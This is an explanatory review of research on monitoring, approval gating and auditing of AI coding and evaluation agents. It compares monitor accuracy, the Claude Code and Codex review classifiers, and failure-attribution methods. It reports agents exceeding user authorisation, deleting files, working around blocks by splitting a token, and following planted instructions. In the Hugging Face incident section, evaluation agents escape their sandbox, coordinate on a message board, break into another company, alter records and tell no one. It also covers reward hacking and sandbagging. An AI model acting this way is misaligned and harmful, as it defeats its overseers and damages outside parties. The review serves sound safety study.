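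In one study's main collections of agent runs, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind an ordinary AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. On comparisons between attempts at the same task by the same agent, early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. The monitors tested included Dubey's released monitor. In replays with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped the agent solve more tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Spending the tokens on more promising tasks worked better than stopping runs early.

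PrefixGuard is vulnerable to this problem because every task in its test data also occurs in its training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. On what appear to be the same 10,832 τ²-Bench runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run using only the results of the agent's other attempts at the same task, and typically got an AUROC of 0.855. The problem should affect the three-step horizon less, because a task's difficulty is a weak predictor of when a run will end.

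The finding concerns the first few turns, when many failing runs haven't gone wrong yet. In one collection of coding runs, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20. In another, it stayed at chance throughout. The results are therefore evidence against being able to predict failure from the start of a run, but much weaker evidence against being able to detect failure once it has begun.

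The same doubt applies to internal activations. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are simple linear formulas, to predict failure from the activations of three small models playing a crafting game and shopping online. In the best case, the AUROC was already 0.86 after the first round. They then stopped runs with high failure scores, using thresholds meant to let 90% of the eventual successes finish. This cut generated tokens by 25% to 60%, but also stopped about one in ten runs that would have succeeded.

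In this study, probes on the model's activations outperformed a monitor of its outward behaviour. When 95% of successful runs had to be allowed to finish, the probes saved 42% of tokens in the shopping task with the smallest model, and the behavioural monitor saved 10%. But the behavioural monitor used only five simple measures, such as the number of earlier errors. Ruan and colleagues kept training and test tasks separate, but their AUROC still compares runs of different tasks, so the probes may only be detecting that the model finds a task hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried probes on two larger coding models and found only a weak early signal when comparing runs of the same task. Detecting hopeless tasks is enough to save tokens, but it is much less useful to an overseer who wants to know whether a particular run has gone wrong.

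### A language model that audits every step

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced the AFTraj-2K collection in *AgentForesight*. They trained a fairly small language model to read every prefix of a run and either let the run continue or name the decisive error. They first trained it on pairs of prefixes that differ by one step, one ending just before the error and the other just after it, so that the model learned to change its verdict at that point. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right step and, because the runs come from teams of agents, the right agent.

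The trained auditor identified the correct step in 59.5% of failures, compared with 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training. They differed far more in false alarms, which occurred in 2.4% of safe runs for the trained auditor and 43.2% for DeepSeek. Small risks per step add up, as in Gao's calculation. An independent false-alarm chance of about 5% per turn would affect 43% of runs of average length, 11.5 turns. Dubey measured almost the same rate, 5.2% per prompt, for a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An untrained judge can therefore seem reliable in a spot check and still interrupt nearly half of all safe runs.

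Zhang and colleagues also tested the auditor on failed runs from an outside benchmark, Who&When, and report a step accuracy of 57.7%, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't have the same denominator. The auditor's figure fits 15 of 26 runs. GPT-4.1's fits either 8 of 21 or 16 of 42, and 42 is the more likely total because several other models' scores in the same comparison fit totals of 41 or 43. If so, the auditor probably raised fewer alarms and picked the correct step in about as many runs. That is useful when false alarms are a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that the auditor finds more failures.

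### Injected and natural failures

Researchers inject failures so that they know exactly when each run went wrong. But injected failures may be easier to detect than natural ones. A monitor might learn the style of the injection, and an abrupt fault at a single step suits an alarm that looks for abrupt changes.

AFTraj-2K gives this objection some support. All of its coding failures and most of its maths failures are injected, while about two thirds of its failures on general research tasks are natural. On a score that combines finding the decisive step with not naming wrong ones, the trained auditor beat DeepSeek by 30 points in coding and 27 in maths, but by only 7 on general research tasks. The three groups also differ in subject and in the agents used, so injection may not fully explain the difference. The labels for natural failures are also a problem, because a panel of language models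 voted on the decisive step, and Shen and colleagues found that such models rarely identify it.

Dubey's own results on natural failures were weak. Thirty runs without injected faults, at a high sampling temperature, produced 11 failures. The agent stopped without an answer in seven, made up a count in three, and mixed in unsupported material in one. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts and had AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. With so few runs, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.11, so there is no evidence that the monitors worked, but also no proof that they rank failures backwards. Even after recalibration on healthy runs at the same temperature, the monitors raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

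A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven silent stops, with no false alarms. Dubey then planned a larger study of made-up facts and decided in advance that it would need at least ten cases, but the 55 new runs produced only two. Some kinds of natural failure can be so rare that a proper test would take thousands of runs, which is a practical reason why injecting failures deliberately remains common.

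Studies that train on the outcomes of real runs avoid the objection because their failures occur naturally. But the point at which each run went wrong is uncertain, and differences between tasks can inflate the scores. I would most trust a monitor that had passed both kinds of test.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

PrefixGuard and the web agent study both used WebArena tasks and a 10% limit on false alarms. PrefixGuard caught 51% to 66% of failures, depending on the horizon, and the best version of the web monitor caught 32%. These rates don't show which monitor is better, because the studies tested them differently. PrefixGuard counts any alarm before the last step, even one raised before anything went wrong, while the web study counts only alarms at or after the first uncorrected error. PrefixGuard was also trained on other attempts at its test tasks, unlike the web monitor. The web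 study had one advantage, since it chose its thresholds on the same runs it used to measure detection.

The remaining studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues test whether the exact step is identified, Ruan and colleagues count saved tokens, and Baidya and colleagues weigh accuracy against how early the warning comes. Even the many monitors in Dubey's study, all tested on the same runs, are hard to rank, because several apparent wins on single collections were ties once he accounted for sample size.

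A company can get a more useful comparison from its own records. It should run each candidate monitor on the same past runs, set every alarm threshold on the same healthy runs, and count only alarms that come after the problem starts and early enough to act on. It also needs several attempts at each task to check whether the monitor can tell a failing run from a hard task.

### Choosing a signal

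| Signal | Cost per step | What it needs | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward behaviour | under a millisecond | healthy runs from the same model, tools and settings | loops, spreading tool errors, abrupt drift | wrong content, silent stops, failures with few steps left |
| Predictor trained on outcomes | no call to a large model | hundreds or thousands of past runs with known outcomes | patterns that came before past failures | broken rules behind a good outcome, perhaps new tasks |
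| Model judge | one model call | instructions, or labelled runs for training | goal drift | corrupted material |
| Activations | a small calculation | the model's weights and labelled runs | tasks the model is likely to fail | early differences between attempts at the same task |
| Fixed rules | almost nothing | someone to write and update them | missing steps, wrong totals, forbidden actions | anything nobody foresaw |

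Fixed rules are the best place to start, because they take little compute, rarely raise false alarms and keep working when the model changes. A statistical monitor of outward behaviour is a sensible second layer for long runs, and a company can fit one with few healthy runs and no record of failures. Once the company has collected enough outcomes, it can also train a predictor. Monitoring activations is worth considering only for those who run the model themselves.

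Running a judge at every step is expensive. Dubey used simulated runs to test calling the judge only when a cheaper monitor flags a problem. This took 6% as many judge calls as judging every step, but kept only 43% of the detections. An earlier estimate had been 82%, assuming the judge would catch 90% of failures, but the real judge caught 55%.

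## Checking an action before it takes effect

All of these monitors score a step after the agent has taken it, which is too late to prevent harm done in one step, such as the PocketOS deletion. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this mostly happened when Codex had full access to the computer and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to create a temporary directory by changing the setting for the user's home folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

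An alarm that accumulates evidence would also rarely go off after a single step. In the invoicing example, CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would go off after one step only if that step scored at least 4.5, and about one failing step in 4,300 scores that high.

A blocking check can use only the prefix and the proposed action. It can't wait for a failing test or another odd step, so it has to accept more false alarms or more misses than an alarm that can wait. With the same bell curves, a check that blocks 5% of healthy steps would stop only 26% of failing ones, and a check that stops 90% of failing steps would block 61% of healthy ones. Many dangerous commands are easier to detect than these failing steps, but the same trade-off applies. The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI have built into their coding agents soften this trade-off in similar ways. Many harmless actions skip review, and a wrongly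 blocked agent can try something else.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, and many stopped paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes using a classifier to approve or block actions in the user's place.

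Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without review, and it can run commands that the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. User rules that would allow almost anything, such as any Python script, stop applying in auto mode. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) contains 4,000 harmless Claude Code actions from real sessions. Auto mode's rules would send 2,110 of them to review, all but 59 of them shell commands.

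The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tools' outputs. If it read the prose, an agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved the action. Attackers can plant malicious instructions in tool outputs. Anthropic also found that including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent that is trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Leaving out the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had clearly asked for. In the final design, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

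Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees and on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused during the session or someone had flagged later.

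| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look clears about 810 of the 850 false alarms. It also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter rightly flagged, and it can't recover any that the filter let through. Making the filter itself less cautious would have been a worse way to cut false alarms to 0.4%. If its scores followed bell curves like those in the invoicing example, it would have let through about 40% of the overeager actions. The reasoning therefore seems to improve the judgement as well as trade more misses for fewer false alarms, although the miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

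In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Other blocks do not apply if the user's message describes the exact action or if someone has written an exception in advance. For actions that must never run, the company recommends fixed rules that apply before the classifier runs.

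### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If there is no user, Claude Code ends the process.

False blocks are less disruptive when the agent can retry. Suppose a run has 400 harmless actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked. About 80% of such runs would have at least one false block, so if every block ended the run, few long tasks would finish. With retries, a run would have an average of 1.6 false blocks, and the agent would usually need one more attempt after each. This is much less disruptive than a live alarm that pauses the run until a person responds.

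However, retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If an agent tried three versions of the same dangerous command, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would do so 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for near-identical commands, because the classifier will tend to classify them the same way. But an agent can also switch to a method the check doesn't recognise, as the OpenAI model did when it split up its authentication token after a block. The limits on repeated denials are therefore a safety measure as well as a way to end pointless loops.

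### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and, by default, blocks network access. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but has to request approval to do anything outside it. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent answers these requests in place of the user.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to the *Auto-review* documentation, it reads the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, and can run its own read-only checks. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information can show where a file or job came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the planted instructions and persuasive explanations that Anthropic tries to keep from its classifier.

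*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

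In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that Auto-review does not cover harm inside the sandbox. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

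It is tempting to compare OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% with Anthropic's 17%, but the companies measured different things:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | most actions other than reading and editing project files | requests to leave the sandbox |
| Dangerous test cases | 52 real actions | synthetic actions |
| Harmless test cases | 10,000 tool calls by employees | sandbox requests that users had approved |
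| Harmless cases blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Either company's set of dangerous cases could be the harder one, and the false alarm rates have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the requests that reached the reviewer; as a share of all the agent's actions, the rate is about 0.07%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 10,000 tool calls reached the classifier. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same tasks and count harm from actions that neither one reviews.

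The closest test to such a comparison covers only planted instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is better evidence for Auto-review, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

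### People as the check

Few people read every approval prompt carefully, though a check that misses 17% of overeager actions compares poorly with someone who does. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor had recruited them, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

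The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands during a session, stopping about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

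The 13.6% rate may not apply to developers in general. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than someone guarding a company's database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is also open to doubt, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click through quickly may reach more prompts.

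The comparison probably also overstates the classifier's advantage. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for it to catch, and the study doesn't report false alarm rates for either people or the classifier, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published a week before making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Even so, people who were three times as attentive would have stopped only about 41% of the commands. The study is decent evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap between people and the classifier.

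Records of actual use are consistent with this. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People may review better if an agent asks them about a few important decisions instead of every command.

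Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have done different kinds of work, so the check may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

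### Requests that leave the target open

The worst figures for auto mode come from an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many items it might cover, and whether it concerned a test system or a live one. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had very similar names. A fixed rule specified which items the agent could touch, and a model labelled each action as safe or unsafe under that rule. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

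The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that skipped review. The test projects kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited these lists directly, and auto mode allows such edits without review. One type of task, deleting old stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be about 64%.

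The rest of the gap is mostly due to the choice of cases. Anthropic used 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so each was noticeable enough for a person to catch. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and made the requests vague about which was which. A command to cancel a permitted job looks just like a command to cancel a forbidden one. To tell them apart, the classifier would often need the list of jobs and owners, which appears in the tool outputs that Anthropic removes.

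As the researchers say, their rates don't contradict Anthropic's and can't be compared with them directly. They tested one model in simulated environments, with one run per request. The 81% miss rate is for deliberately borderline cases, so it isn't an estimate for everyday work, but it does show that auto mode offers little protection in such cases. With the check on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 without it. The classifier was more cautious on live systems, but this mainly caused false alarms. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

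More precise rules can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested classifiers on synthetic tool calls, first with general rules and then with examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. The examples raised the share of violations caught for all 23 models tested and reduced false alarms for 21. One model went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while its false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, and synthetic violations may be easier to describe in advance than real ones. Still, adding examples is a simple improvement for a company to try on its own past actions.

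### Judging a command by its effects

Better rules don't help when the text of a command doesn't show the danger. A command that rebuilds a program may delete only temporary files in one project but all the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless script.

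Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's environment, runs the command in isolation, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The researchers compared this with approval based on less evidence:

| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
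|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When given the whole dialogue, the model let through less harm but blocked more of the safe counterparts. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm further but not false alarms, because those effects were still uncertain. Only observing a trial run of the command reduced both harm and false alarms. The trial run provides some of the evidence an audit would normally use later, while the action can still be reversed.

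The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code. Both versions used an OpenAI model to make the decisions, so 62.7% isn't the rate for Anthropic's own product. The trial run adds about half a second to an approved command, and the approval typically takes about three seconds.

Anthropic has also been giving its classifier more facts about the environment. The classifier now receives the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. After changes of this kind, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

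A trial run might miss a script that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful until the real run, or one that spreads its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues tested neither case. Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, so it blocks network access during the trial. In the PocketOS case, it would have reported only an attempt to contact the cloud provider, not that the call would delete a database. For actions on outside services, the check still has to judge the request itself, and an undo window like the one Railway added is still more dependable.

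## Auditing finished runs

Some failures get past every check and alarm, and others show only in the outcome. An audit of a finished run tries to establish what happened, when the run went wrong and how serious the failure was. For the invoicing run, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the trajectory, the files and the test results to storage that the agent cannot write to.
2. Write down the question, such as whether the agent concealed its failure or merely failed to fix the bug.
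3. Choose the runs to read, which might include every run in which the agent edited a test.
4. Reconstruct events from the tool records, treating the agent's final report as a claim to be checked.
5. Estimate the onset, using later steps as evidence (smoothing).
6. Check each finding against the raw record, for example by comparing the two rewritten tests with the originals.
7. Grade the severity by criteria written in advance.

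### What to keep

A trajectory often shows what an agent did but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to three kinds of cause: the system's design and training, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's own errors in reading, understanding, deciding or acting. It then identifies the records an investigator needs to tell these causes apart.

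| Record | What to keep | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | system and user prompts, web pages and other outside material, written reasoning, actions, the output of any filters, timestamps | what the agent had in front of it when it acted |
| System records | exact model version, settings such as the random seed, a log of changes to the model and the software around it | whether an update introduced the problem |
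| Tool records | version, permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after use | whether the fault was in the tool or the agent |

A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why the logs matter. In 2025, researchers reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information what had happened, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden command for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway.

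They recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. Logs from riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions, should be kept longer from the start. Their example of a default is 30 days, which is how long Anthropic then stored users' inputs and outputs. Anthropic's own review of its cybersecurity tests would have failed under a limit that short, because the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents it found in July were up to about three months old, and the one it found in August was about seven months old. Meta's disclosure that its models had broken into real systems also came only in the weeks after OpenAI's incident, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out.

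### Finding the step that went wrong

Most research on locating failures builds on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents into the Who&When benchmark. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before discussing them with the others. At best, AI named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

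Newer models still do badly when they read the whole log at once. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models this way on the same 184 runs, and they named the right step in 15% to 18% of cases. With the paper's method, the best of the three named the right step in 52.7% of cases and the right agent in 72.3%.

The method links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each mistake came from and which later steps relied on it, and tries to identify which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked one film when comparing this ranking with a second ranking, and step 19 gave a count of five instead of six. The links led from the wrong count back to step 16, where the agent had the correct table but misread it.

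This advantage mostly disappears if it is enough to get within three steps of the error. The method did so in 69% to 72% of runs, compared with 61% to 73% for reading the whole log at once. An auditor needs the exact step to explain a failure, but one who is only deciding how far to roll back could use the simpler whole-log method and add a margin of a few steps. The estimate would still be off by more than three steps in roughly a third of runs.

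Missing information accounts for part of the difficulty. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote, but leave out much of what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this prevents a reliable diagnosis in at least 21% of the runs. They recorded 220 other failures in full, including each agent's inputs and the system's design, and tested an AI auditor with different parts of the record:

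| What the auditor had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the task's correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Full record and the correct answer | 66% | 30% |
| Full record without the correct answer | 59% | 26% |
| Full record, the correct answer and the ability to re-run the agents | 67% | 33% |

The inputs helped the auditor most. Without them, but with everything else, it named the right step in 19% of cases. Re-running the agents helped it find the right step in only about seven more of 220 failures. The auditor used re-runs to test steps it already suspected, so they were little help when it had overlooked the real error. Even with the full record and re-runs, it named the wrong step in two out of three cases.

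Some of these wrong answers may be disagreements about blame. By the Who&When definition, the invoicing run went wrong at step 21. If a second agent responsible for checking that edit had approved it, Chen and colleagues would blame the approval instead. Before discussing the cases, their human experts also disagreed fairly often about which step was at fault. An accuracy of 30% therefore means agreement with the experts' final opinion, which is weaker evidence than the drops in the chance of success that Shen and colleagues measured through repeated restarts.

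Planting errors avoids the need for opinions about where a run went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails. Deng and colleagues reached 80% on 300 of these runs, but models that only read the log reached about 70%, so the task is much easier. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that let predictors match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps with each other.

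A company can guard against such inflated scores when it tests an auditor on past failures of its own agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing the auditor with rules that always blame the first, middle or last step. If the auditor can't beat the best of these rules, the test hasn't shown that reading the run helps it.

### The Hugging Face incident

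Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can audit it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Agents got onto the internet, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The break-in began on July 11. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems eight days later, on July 19, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on July 16.

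The agents had been using message boards since May, and OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | a security alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
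| July 5 | signs that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | an alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight and assumes that the team would have acted on the alert. In June, staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of activity and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

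### The METR and Redwood investigation

After the incident, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted API credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed questions covered topics such as the agents' reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

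The first transcripts the investigators received left out most of the attack. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the coverage, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three to the transcripts it had. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then searched for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. When METR repeated its test, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and linked another six to an agent in the set.

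Using the fuller record, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did.

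Comparing runs also pointed to a cause that would be hard to see in any one run. Agents with apparently impossible tasks had kept looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The record was far too long for the three investigators to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read selected passages themselves. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes.

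The analysts also tended to adopt the outlook of the agents they were studying. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another analyst review the case, and its assessment was even more misleading. It suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

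Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, though people could not have done the work in six days.

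The analysts' estimates of when each action took place were easier to verify. The transcripts did not record these times, so the analysts estimated them from points where an agent had seen the time. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

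Nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on the board is missing from the transcripts, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. Agents had altered some of the records, and although the alterations the investigators found were small and easy to spot, they could not rule out others that left no trace. Agents had also edited log files within their reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system recorded. This is a good practical reason to keep the main record out of an agent's reach.

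The investigators could not question or re-run the main model either, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. This ruled out restarts like those that changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents. A company that has to contain a dangerous model should still keep a secure way for investigators to run it.

### How far to trust an AI auditor

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models on transcripts that people had labelled. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities. Researchers had typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling an agent to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so natural sandbagging may be harder or easier to catch. Two other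 models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the audit.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case. The estimates can still go badly wrong when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, an auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 575 runs, or 5.75% of the total. The company can correct for the false alarms:

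share of bad runs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives the right answer, 1%. But if the false alarm rate is really 4.5% and the company still assumes 5%, the formula gives about 0.3%. For rare behaviour, it is safer for people to check the flagged runs. The Who&When experts needed 27 minutes per run, and at that rate checking all 575 would take about 260 hours.

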